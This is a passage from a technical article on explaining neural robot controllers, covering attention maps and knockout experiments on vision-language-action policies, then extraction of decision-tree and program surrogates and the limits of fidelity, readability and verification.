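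Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer k to get a matrix Aₖ and computes

R = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, with Ãₖ = ½(Aₖ + I)

where L is the number of layers. The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes a layer unchanged. In the example, the action token's second-layer row becomes 0.5 for itself, 0.45 for the wall and 0.05 for the person. The wall token's first-layer row becomes 0.6 for the wall and 0.4 for the person. Multiplying them gives the wall 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the person 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23. The person's share of the image total rises from 10% to 46%.

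Rollout accounts for mixing but still uses only the attention weights, so it would miss the short value vector in the previous example. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks between attention layers and assumes that every layer keeps exactly half of the old token. Sinks are also a problem in models such as OpenVLA, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token in the sequence can therefore attend only to itself, so any share that rollout assigns to it stays there, and its total share can only grow as the calculation goes back through the layers.

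### The dispute of 2019

Researchers in language processing argued about these maps before VLAs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer that classified texts and answered questions about them. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and usually found weak agreement. They then shuffled the weights or searched for ones as different as possible from the originals, and often found weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They argued that the original weights can't be the reason for an answer if attention to quite different words gives the same answer.

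Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without requiring that a single network could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention. This was harder, and success varied by dataset. On some datasets, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention matters. They also transferred weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped it more than those from the networks trained to attend differently, so the original weights contained information about which words were useful.

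Both results can be true. Trained attention carries information about relevance, even though several attention patterns can be compatible with the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as one possible explanation but did not establish that it is the only faithful one. Neither paper tested anything like a VLA, in which dozens of attention layers feed into one another, but both imply that showing a network depended on a token requires intervening on the network.

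### Blocking the links

*VLA-Trace* makes such interventions on π0.5 and OpenVLA. It first compares each network's internal representations before and after robot training. Text representations changed most in π0.5, while image and combined image-text representations changed most in OpenVLA. A changed representation may not influence the action, so the study then uses attention knockout.

Knockout adds a very large negative number to qᵢ · kⱼ / √d for the chosen links, which makes their weights zero. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Knockout doesn't change the network's trained parameters or its camera images.

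The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with 200 episodes in each of four task suites. LIBERO-10 contains long tasks, most with two subgoals. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Blocked links | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | From actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
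| π0.5 | From actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text, and from actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | From actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | From actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | To the image, before actions begin | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

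An attention map can mislead badly when earlier layers have mixed the tokens, as results on the Goal suite show. All ten tasks in the suite use the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart. π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of episodes even when its action tokens could not attend to the text. Its success fell to 11.5% when image and text tokens could not exchange information beforehand. The instruction evidently reached the action through the image tokens, so a map of the attention from actions to words would have made the instruction look unnecessary.

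OpenVLA still reached up to 44% success when its actions had no direct access to the image, but only because its text tokens had already collected visual information. When the text tokens were also cut off from the image, it never succeeded. OpenVLA therefore depends completely on the image, although it depends less than π0.5 on the direct link from actions to image.

### What the control knockouts reveal

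A knockout disturbs the network, so success might fall because of the disturbance rather than the missing information. *VLA-Trace* therefore also blocks links that should matter little. In π0.5, blocking the words of the instruction while the model generated its actions lowered success by 1.3 percentage points on average, while blocking the image lowered it by 95.9 points. In OpenVLA, blocking a line-break token lowered success by 0.4 points, while blocking the prompt lowered it by 70.5. The large losses are therefore not a general effect of blocking links.

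One control went wrong. Blocking the start marker and final line break in π0.5's text together, neither of which describes the task, reduced success on LIBERO-10 from 93.5% to 57.5%, while blocking the instruction itself reduced it only to 86.0%. The start marker is probably the attention sink that Wang and colleagues observed. Removing a sink shifts its attention weight to other tokens, so the network may need the sink even though it contains no information. Much of the drop in success from blocking all text on LIBERO-10 may therefore be unrelated to language.

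In the table, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced π0.5 to 0% on LIBERO-10, but also blocking the text from the action tokens brought it back to 71.5%. Lost information can't explain the drop to 0%, because the second condition removes more information. Text tokens that had never received visual information may have disrupted the action tokens. A knockout that ruins the behaviour therefore shows that the network fails under that particular change, but not that it normally gets essential information through the blocked links.

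When the instruction could no longer affect its actions, π0.5 still had a 71.5% success rate on the long LIBERO-10 tasks, apparently because each scene is enough to identify the task. On the Goal suite, its success rate in the same condition was 10.5%, about what a robot would achieve by always doing the same task out of the ten.

*VLA-Trace* also edited the instructions directly. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, and changing "book" to "mug" lowered it from 90% to 30%. But success rose from 75% to 100% when the instruction asked for a red mug instead of a white one, and from 55% to 60% when ketchup replaced tomato sauce. *VLA-Trace* concludes that the policy often stays with the original task. That conclusion fits the knockouts, but it is unclear from the results table whether success means completing the original task or the edited one. The 100% for the red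 mug would mean that the policy ignored the changed word if success refers to the original task, but that it followed the new instruction every time if success refers to the edited one. Recording which object the arm picked up would show which reading is correct.

### Do localisation scores measure dependence?

To measure where attention falls, *VLA-Trace* averages it over the action tokens and compares the resulting map with the simulator's outlines of the robot and the task objects. With Aⱼ as the attention on patch j, M as the set of patches inside the outlines and H as the tenth of patches with the most attention, the scores are

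Mass = Σ_{j in M} Aⱼ / Σⱼ Aⱼ

IoU₉₀ = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Hit = 1 if the patch with the most attention lies in M, otherwise 0

The sum in the denominator of Mass covers all image patches. The paper reports averages on LIBERO-10:

| Score | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass, robot and objects | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| IoU₉₀, robot and objects | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| IoU₉₀, objects only | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Hit, robot and objects | 0.96 | 0.63 |

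IoU₉₀ has a ceiling, so the overlap scores can look low even when the overlap is good. If the robot and objects filled 40% of the image and H, which covers 10%, lay entirely inside them, the score would be 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Mass also depends on how much of the image the robot and objects fill. A Mass of 0.6 is less impressive when attention spread evenly over the same image would score 0.4.

Blocking the direct link to the image did far more damage to π0.5 than to OpenVLA on three of the four suites, although peak hits suggest that OpenVLA relies much more on the robot and the objects. Mass puts π0.5 slightly ahead, which agrees with the knockouts. This is weak support for Mass, because even a random score would rank two policies correctly half the time. The attention scores also come from LIBERO-10, where the same knockout left both policies at 0 or 1% success and so can't show which one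 relies more on the image.

A more basic reason not to expect agreement is that all these scores measure how attention is distributed within the image, not how much the image receives compared with the text. A policy that gave the image 1% of its attention, all of it on the cup, would get a perfect Mass and a perfect Hit.

Covering parts of the camera image gives a more direct test. When *VLA-Trace* painted over the target object with the background colour, average success fell by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. On LIBERO-10 alone, π0.5 fell from 75% to 0% and OpenVLA from 54% to 5%. Yet OpenVLA has a slightly higher overlap score for objects. Painting over the whole robot reduced success more for OpenVLA, by 69 points compared with 56 for π0.5, and OpenVLA almost never succeeded with its arm hidden. Mass and Hit treat the robot and objects as one region, so they can't distinguish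 a policy that relies on seeing the object from one that relies on seeing the arm.

The maps follow the task as it progresses. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove in the first half of the episode to the pot in the second. This makes attention useful for checking whether the policy has moved on to the next subgoal, but a policy that only tracked whatever was nearest to its gripper would show a similar shift.

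### Similar attention, different sensitivity

Jain and Wallace found different attention patterns with the same output. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, report the reverse: nearly unchanged attention in a policy whose dependence on the image had changed. STAR is a method for altering a trained VLA while it runs. Each layer normally adds an update Δh to the internal values of the action tokens. In the last third of the layers, STAR adds a running average instead,

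mₖ = β mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) Δhₖ

where k is the layer and β varies between 0.25 and 0.55 in π0.5, depending on how steadily the arm has been moving. The aim is to carry information about the task object into the last layers, where Zhao and colleagues had found that its influence fades.

The object's influence on the action tokens was measured as ‖h − h′‖ / ‖h‖, where h and h′ are the tokens' internal values before and after the object is painted over in the image's average colour. At π0.5's last layer, STAR raised this ratio from 0.056 to 0.087. The share of the action's gradient that fell on the object also rose in all five variants of the benchmark. But the attention maps looked much the same with and without STAR, and the fraction of attention on the object hardly changed in any layer.

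Some of this similarity follows from the design, because STAR changes what happens after each attention calculation. But the altered values feed into the queries of the following layers, so attention could have shifted there. STAR made the policy more sensitive to the image in general and a little more so to the object. Zhao and colleagues report that, without STAR, the object's effect was 1.81 times that of painting over a control region of similar size. With STAR, the ratio was 1.98. Dividing the object's effects by these ratios shows that the control region's effect also rose, by about 42%.

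Neither change was visible in the attention maps, so a developer who used them to check whether STAR worked would have concluded that it did nothing. STAR's effect on the robot's behaviour is harder to establish. π0.5's average success on the benchmark rose from 48.2% to 50.1%, and a physical arm succeeded 19 times out of 40 instead of 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Which image tokens can the policy lose?

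A VLA runs faster if it discards most of its image tokens, and many systems use attention to choose which to keep. The choice is a practical test of attention as a measure of importance, since a robot that loses a token it needs will fail more often. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *POKE*, compared attention with what they call action sensitivity,

sᵢ = ‖Jᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)‖

where xᵢ is an image token, x̄ is the average token from the same camera and Jᵢ is the derivative of the action with respect to xᵢ. The score estimates how far the action would move if the average replaced the token. In one example, the tokens with the most attention covered the bowl and the gripper but missed the plate that was the target of the task. The tokens with the highest action sensitivity included the plate.

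Lee and colleagues trained small networks to predict either attention or action sensitivity from the current observation, then kept the 32 of 512 tokens with the highest predicted scores. The training method and the selection rule were the same for both. The table shows success rates in percent, including their results for random selection and for all 512 tokens. OpenVLA-OFT is the newer version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions.

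| Policy and suite | All 512 tokens | Random 32 | Attention | Action sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 97.2 | 15.6 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-10 | 93.4 | 10.0 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| π0.5, Object | 97.8 | 20.4 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 92.4 | 4.8 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

Action sensitivity was better in all four comparisons, and in four more with a selection rule that also avoids redundant tokens. Some of the gaps were no larger than the variation between training runs, but they all favored action sensitivity, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The comparison with random selection shows that the attention weights were still related to what the policy needed, because a small set of tokens chosen by attention preserved most of its performance.

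Action sensitivity also has weaknesses. The derivative it relies on can be zero for an input that matters, as it was for the speed controller's distance reading at 3 metres. It also scores one token at a time. Still, a direct check on OpenVLA-OFT supported the method. Compared with keeping 32 random tokens, keeping the 32 most sensitive moved the action a quarter as far from its original value, and keeping the 32 least sensitive moved it 1.84 times as far. All the experiments were in simulation.

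Lee and colleagues also found that when a system discards tokens according to the attention from the previous step, it tends to discard the same ones again, because a discarded token receives no attention in the later layers and so scores low. When one such system relied on past attention alone, it kept almost exactly the same positions from step to step and succeeded in 3.4% of episodes. Taking the attention from a run with all tokens present raised the success rate to 69.4%. An attention map from a robot that discards tokens can therefore be dark in places only because the system had already discarded the tokens there.

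### What attention can predict

The strongest evidence for attention maps comes from *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study of how robots cope with unfamiliar scenes. The researchers left 14 existing vision networks unchanged and trained policies on top of them. Their method, AFA, adds one attention layer between the vision network and the policy. The layer's query is a trained list of numbers, so imitation training can adjust which patches contribute to the policy's visual input. They trained the policies on ten simulated tasks, then changed the lighting or the table's texture.

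Tsagkas and colleagues measured the fraction of attention that fell on the robot and the task objects during the expert demonstrations, for the seven transformers among the vision networks. This fraction correlated with success in the changed scenes at 0.81. They also calculated the entropy of the attention, −Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ, which is higher when attention is spread more widely. Its correlation with success was −0.87. AFA improved both measures and usually raised success in changed scenes, in some cases tripling it.

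These correlations compare vision networks rather than individual decisions. Policies built on networks with focused attention tend to cope better with change, so a developer could use the maps to choose a network before testing it on a robot. But the correlations don't show that a bright patch caused any particular movement. A vision network that represents small regions well might produce both focused maps and robust policies, without the focused maps causing the robustness. The maps can therefore predict success reliably on average without helping to explain a single failed grasp.

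The entropy result supports this interpretation. Entropy doesn't depend on where attention falls, so a map concentrated on a distracting object would score as well as one concentrated on the target. Yet entropy predicted success at least as well as attention on the relevant regions. Some of the correlation may also come from combining policies with and without AFA, because AFA improved both attention and success. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of policies. In *VLA-Trace*, π0.5 spread its attention more widely than OpenVLA and succeeded far more often, although in familiar scenes.

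The evidence for AFA is more than correlational, because Tsagkas and colleagues changed the attention and observed the behaviour. When a physical arm had to put a small box into a tin, the ordinary policy and the AFA policy both succeeded in over 80% of trials without clutter. With distracting objects on the table, the ordinary policy's success rate fell to 17.5%, while the AFA policy's fell only to 75.0%. The AFA maps stayed mostly on the relevant objects, while the ordinary ones covered every eye-catching item. AFA's weights are also more directly connected to the action than those of a typical VLA layer, because all the visual information passes through this one attention layer before reaching the policy. But the vision network has already mixed the patches by then, and the value vectors still determine what each patch contributes.

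Wang and colleagues use attention to decide how many actions from a predicted chunk a robot should carry out before it takes a new image. Longer stretches give smoother movement but delay the robot's reactions. They found that the action tokens in π0.5 attend strongly to the first and last actions of the chunk, and that this attention drops sharply for actions further away. Their method, AutoHorizon, treats the point where the attention levels off as the limit of what the policy can reliably predict, and takes a new image there. In their demonstration, the robot carried out longer stretches while reaching for a cube than while grasping it. They report that the method did better than fixed lengths chosen by extensive testing.

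This makes the attention weights a useful signal for control, but interpreting them as confidence needs separate evidence. The first and last actions behave like attention sinks, which elsewhere receive weight without contributing much information. A rule based only on the arm's speed might also shorten the stretches near a grasp. Comparing AutoHorizon with such a rule would help show whether the weights carry any extra information about the policy's own limits.

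## Can a neural controller be rewritten as rules?

Saliency maps, Shapley values and attention maps each explain one action at a time. Rule extraction tries to describe the whole policy with a surrogate model, usually a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no question about the inputs ("is the obstacle nearer than 2 metres?"), and each leaf gives an action. Each path from the first question to a leaf is an if-then rule. The method needs only the network's actions, not its weights or gradients.

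### Growing a tree from the network's actions

The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries each input with many thresholds and keeps the input and threshold that best separate states with different actions. It repeats this within each resulting group until the tree reaches a size limit.

The simplest approach is to record the network driving and fit a tree once, but this often fails in a closed loop. Suppose the robot always starts 2 metres from an obstacle, with nobody present, and each recording lasts four seconds. The robot slows as it approaches and never gets nearer than 0.27 metres, where its speed is still 0.135 m/s. The recordings contain no lower speed, so the slowest leaf of a tree fitted to them would drive the robot into the obstacle.

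DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples:

1. Run the policy and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree drive, and record the states it gets into.
4. Ask the policy what it would have done in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the data, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

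In the example, whenever a decision tree drives the robot closer than 0.27 metres, DAgger queries the controller for the right speed at that distance. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks. DAgger gave better results than a single round of fitting on simple control tasks and on simulated robots.

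### Weighting the costly mistakes

DAgger treats every state alike, although some mistakes matter far more than others. In Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is travelling away, but one wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which adds a weight to each state s:

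w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward if the network continues from s. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the robot takes action a once and the network continues after that. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action. VIPER runs DAgger but draws its training examples in proportion to their weights, so more of the tree's splits apply to states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. It keeps the best tree from all rounds.

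On Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

The weights are harder to compute for many robots. Finding the worst action is easy when the policy picks from a list, but Kohler and colleagues could not use the weighting with networks that output continuous actions. A policy trained only by imitation has no reward estimates. For networks without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. In a policy trained by imitation, that would measure how unusual an action was among the demonstrations, which may have little to do with how much damage it would cause.

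### Constant leaves, linear leaves and formulas

A leaf can hold a fixed action or a small formula. With formulas, four leaves reproduce the speed controller exactly:

| Person detected? | Obstacle nearer than 2 m? | Speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × d |
| No | No | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × d |
| Yes | No | 0.2 |

If every leaf must hold a fixed speed, the tree must approximate the slopes with steps. To stay within 0.05 m/s of the controller, each leaf can cover a speed range of at most 0.1 m/s. With nobody present, the speed rises from 0 to 1 m/s between 0 and 2 metres, so the tree needs 10 leaves, each covering 20 centimetres. The case where a person is detected needs two more. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 m/s raises the total from 12 leaves to 60.

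In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) built a linear model tree to imitate a neural network that docked a simulated ship. The network set the force and direction of two rotating thrusters and the force of a third, sideways one. Its nine inputs included the ship's speed, its position relative to the berth and the nearest obstacle. The tree had 681 leaves, each with linear formulas for all five outputs. Gjærum and colleagues built it in rounds, adding data from runs that the previous tree had failed.

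The tree ran alongside the network, which kept control of the ship. The tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range. When the tree steered instead, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network, though the two usually followed similar paths. They differed most in the runs where the network itself crashed, so the tree's explanations would be least reliable for the runs an accident investigator would most need to understand. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using a large gap between the tree and the network to alert a human supervisor. Comparing the two at every step would also show the crew when to ignore the tree's explanation.

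To explain one decision, they score each input f by its share of the leaf's formula,

I_f = a_f x_f / Σⱼ |aⱼ xⱼ|

where x_f is the input's value and a_f its coefficient. They acknowledge that this leaves out the questions on the way to the leaf. The speed controller shows how serious the omission can be. At d = 1 with a person present, the leaf's formula is 0.1 × d, so the distance gets 100% of the credit and the person gets none. Yet the person was the reason for choosing that leaf and its lower slope. Reading the rule in full ("a person is present and the obstacle is nearer than 2 metres, so drive at 0.1 × d") avoids this error.

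Symbolic regression tries combinations of operations, such as addition, multiplication and minimum, to find a single formula, rather than a tree, that fits the network's actions. Acero and Li applied it to robot locomotion in 2024. For the speed controller, the ideal result is the original formula, which is shorter than any of the trees. But if the search didn't include the minimum operation, it could only approximate the bend at 2 metres, and its formula would show a smooth change that the controller doesn't make.

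A surrogate can also be a short program. One example from Kohler and colleagues drives a car whose engine is too weak to climb out of a valley. The program uses the car's position x and velocity v to score each of three actions, then picks the action with the highest score. The score for pushing left is 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575. Near the bottom of the valley (x = −0.5), the program pushes left if the car is already rolling left at more than about 0.009 units per step, and otherwise nearly always pushes right. The car builds up momentum by swinging back and forth. The program is only a few lines long, but a reader has to do some algebra to find this strategy in it.

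### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's actions match the policy's on the same states. For a list of actions, it is the fraction of n test states in which they agree:

fidelity = (1/n) Σₛ 1[T(s) = π(s)]

where T is the tree, π the policy, and the bracket counts 1 when the two actions are equal and 0 otherwise. Continuous actions rarely match exactly, so researchers report an average error or count actions within some tolerance.

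A high fidelity figure can be misleading because a robot acts many times in a row. If the tree has 97% fidelity and steps are independent, the chance that it agrees with the policy on all of 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. π0.5 runs at 50 commands per second, so 100 steps take two seconds. After the first disagreement, a robot run by the tree may be in a different place from one run by the policy, and fidelity on shared states no longer indicates how far their behaviour will diverge.

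An error that stays within tolerance can still change the outcome. The 10-leaf tree for the speed controller is always within 0.05 m/s of the correct speed. For the last 20 centimetres, its leaf sets a speed of 0.05 m/s, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.1. Under the original controller, the robot never reaches the obstacle, but under the tree, a robot starting 1 metre away hits it after about seven seconds. An extra leaf that stops the robot within 10 centimetres of the obstacle would prevent the collision, but the fidelity score doesn't show that this leaf is needed, because both trees score 100% at that tolerance.

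Bastani and colleagues prove a more extreme result with an imaginary row of squares. The agent starts in the middle. One prize lies just below a square near the left end, and another, smaller by less than one point, lies at the right end. The network goes left and then turns down to collect the larger prize. A policy that always goes left wins nothing, but it differs from the network in only one square, so its fidelity would be 99.7% in a version of the task with 300 time steps. A policy that always goes right wins nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

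Fidelity also depends on which states are used for testing. If a person is present in only 1% of the speed controller's recordings, a tree that ignores people can still have 99% fidelity.

Real disagreements also aren't independent. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracted trees from networks that controlled a team of simulated drones searching a 20 × 20 grid for targets. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of states. Of the disagreements, 68% happened in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range, but only 7% happened within two cells of another drone.

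Farooq and Iqbal wanted to prove safety properties of the trees and transfer them to the networks. In the worst case, every disagreement causes a collision, so the networks' collision probability could exceed the trees' by up to the disagreement rate multiplied by the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, this bound is more than 400%, so it doesn't limit the collision probability. They therefore simulated the original networks. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of runs, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees, but the drones found all the targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The safety result transferred well, probably because so few disagreements came just before a possible collision. However, the simulations measured the networks' collision rate directly, so the trees were not needed to estimate it.

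### The same behaviour from different rules

A surrogate can do the task yet follow different rules from the controller it is meant to explain. In the corridor with the bright floor, a decision tree that splits on brightness instead of on the person will match the speed controller perfectly. More rounds of DAgger won't help, because the floor is still bright whenever somebody is there, whichever policy is driving. To expose the error, the developer has to test the controller on combinations missing from the recordings, such as a bright floor with nobody on it.

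*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports signs of such a difference in a simulated electricity grid. The network relieved overloaded lines by changing how parts of the grid were connected, choosing from 219 actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to the network's decisions in stressed conditions. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but it kept the grid running longer than the network did. It lasted the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

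The tree and the network also seemed to rely on different inputs. When Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time, the network's choices depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree's depended most on how the grid was connected. This comparison isn't conclusive, because shuffling, like marginal removal, can misjudge the importance of linked inputs such as these. The tree may have performed better simply because it always gave the same answer in the same situation, while the network chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly. The tree also chose a different action from the network in more than a fifth of cases, so an operator would be unwise to use it to explain why the network had switched a line.

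A tree can also differ from the network in how it carries out an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a network balances a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart with a continuously varying force. A tree seven questions deep kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but it had only a limited set of forces and switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other where the network had pushed smoothly. In a physical machine, such switching would wear out the motors. Someone who read the tree to learn how the network balances the pole would be right about the direction of each push but wrong about its size.

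The speed controller's 12-leaf tree has the same fault. With a person present, it sets the speed to 0.15 m/s beyond 1 metre and 0.05 m/s below that. A one-millimetre sensor error at the threshold could triple the speed, whereas the original controller would barely change its output.

### How many rules can a person read?

Even an accurate tree is often too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 questions for each drone, at a depth of 15. At five seconds per question, reading one drone's tree would take two and a half hours. Raising the depth limit to 20 more than doubled the trees' size but increased fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%. A follow-up paper on the docking ship, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees with User Adapted Visualization* (2022), acknowledges that nobody could work through the whole 681-leaf tree by hand, though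 a person can follow parts of it.

Counting nodes is a crude measure of readability, because one decision uses only a single route through the tree. Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each calculation written out and no loops or library functions. They then used the time the program took to compute an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

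Unless the calculations were written out, policies of the same type scored almost the same however many parameters they had, because efficient library code hid the difference. Once they were written out, trees were easier to follow than neural networks for a single decision, as people had reported in earlier user studies, but a small network could be shorter to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy with the best balance of readability and performance depended on the game. It was a small neural network in a moon-landing game and a tree in Pong. None of the small policies mastered Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

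These measures allow comparisons across thousands of policies, which would be impractical with human readers, but they don't show whether people can understand the rules. Renaming "distance to obstacle" as "input 7" would hardly change either score, and a multiplication that takes a computer almost no time may keep a person from following the rule.

Pruning makes a tree smaller after training. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and count how often each node is used while the tree performs the task. Their method removes the least-used nodes in batches, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the reward stays high enough. If not, it halves the batch and tries again. In a moon-landing task, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, but its score fell from 89.8% to 78.4% of the network's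 score.

The score did not change steadily between those two figures. It fell to 52.4% at 116 leaves before recovering, and the 31-leaf tree scored only 63.9%. Scores also varied widely between landings, so part of the 32-leaf tree's advantage may be luck. Pruning accepts a change if the reward holds up, without checking whether the smaller tree still agrees with the network. Each cut can therefore make the tree a better guide to landing but a less accurate description of how the network lands. A rule for an emergency is especially at risk of being cut, since few test runs may use it.

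### From a decision path to a sentence

Another way to cope with a large tree is to show only the path behind one decision, which in Farooq and Iqbal's trees has at most 15 questions. The path also shows which thresholds, if crossed, would have led to another action. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists linear model trees as a source of real-time counterfactuals.

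Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to turn such a path into prose. They fit a tree with DAgger, extract the path for the current state and translate its conditions into text. They give this text and a description of the task to the language model, which then explains why the agent acted as it did. Including the path is meant to keep the model from making up a reason that merely fits the scene.

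The test used simulated rescue workers with hand-written strategies, so the correct explanation was known. One strategy was to explore every room before clearing any rubble. In 20 situations where clearing rubble first would have led to the same next step, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly 90% of the time when given the path. When given recorded examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or only the current scene, it was always wrong, because it defaulted to the strategy of clearing rubble as soon as possible. This is good evidence that the path constrains the text. But a hand-written strategy consists of conditions that a tree can copy easily, and a neural network's behaviour may be harder to break down into such conditions.

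Paths also led to fewer invented statements but didn't eliminate them, and the 29 participants in a study couldn't reliably tell which statements were invented. The tree may misrepresent the network, and the text may add a second error by misrepresenting the tree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the network's actual process. A developer can at least check the text against the path automatically, for instance by rejecting any sentence that mentions an input the path didn't use.

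### Rules need inputs with names

The main obstacle for robots is that a rule is only as clear as the inputs it uses. A tree fitted to camera images would test whether the pixel in row 112 and column 87 is brighter than some value. The result means nothing to a person, and it changes when the camera moves slightly. Zhang and colleagues list images among the inputs their method can't handle.

Researchers usually work around this by giving the tree different inputs from the network's. Bastani and colleagues imitated a Pong network that received images, but they gave their tree the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. Kohler and colleagues did the same for their Atari games. Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. When the trees had only the drones' 14 original readings, fidelity dropped from 97.9% to 78.2%. Al-Tamari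 and Kadour combined the pole's angle and its rate of change into a single "urgency" number, because a tree that splits on one input at a time needs many steps to approximate a diagonal boundary.

Good features make the tree smaller and more accurate, but its rules can only use those features. Suppose a developer runs an object detector on a VLA's camera images and fits a tree to the detected positions of the cup, the plate and the gripper. If the VLA steers by the edge of the table, no rule can include the edge. The tree will instead use whichever of the three positions best predicts the movement, probably the cup's, since the cup is in roughly the same place relative to the table edge in most recordings. The rules would look plausible but hide the VLA's shortcut. A saliency map doesn't need a list of features, so the developer could use one to find features to add before fitting the tree.

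### Putting the tree in charge

One answer to all these doubts is to replace the network with the tree. If the tree does the task well enough, it can control the robot itself, and its rules don't need to match the network's. Engineers can also verify a tree, which means proving that it meets a requirement in every state within some range, not only in the states they tested.

Bastani and colleagues rewrote a neural controller as a decision tree for a simplified Pong in which the paddle only has to keep the ball in play. The 31-node tree played perfectly in their tests. They then wrote the tree and the physics of the ball as linear inequalities and used a solver to search for any start that would lead to a loss. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The original network handled that start correctly, so the extraction had introduced the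 fault. After they added one rule at the top of the tree to correct it, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. They couldn't say whether the network had faults elsewhere.

Such a proof depends on its model of the world. For pole balancing, Bastani and colleagues proved safety only for the first ten time steps, using simplified physics. In harder tasks, the tree may also not perform well enough to replace the network. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree earned a reward of 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. On the same robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree came much closer to its network (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly if the network's strategy is hard to express as a tree, and presents a way to train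 the tree on the task directly.

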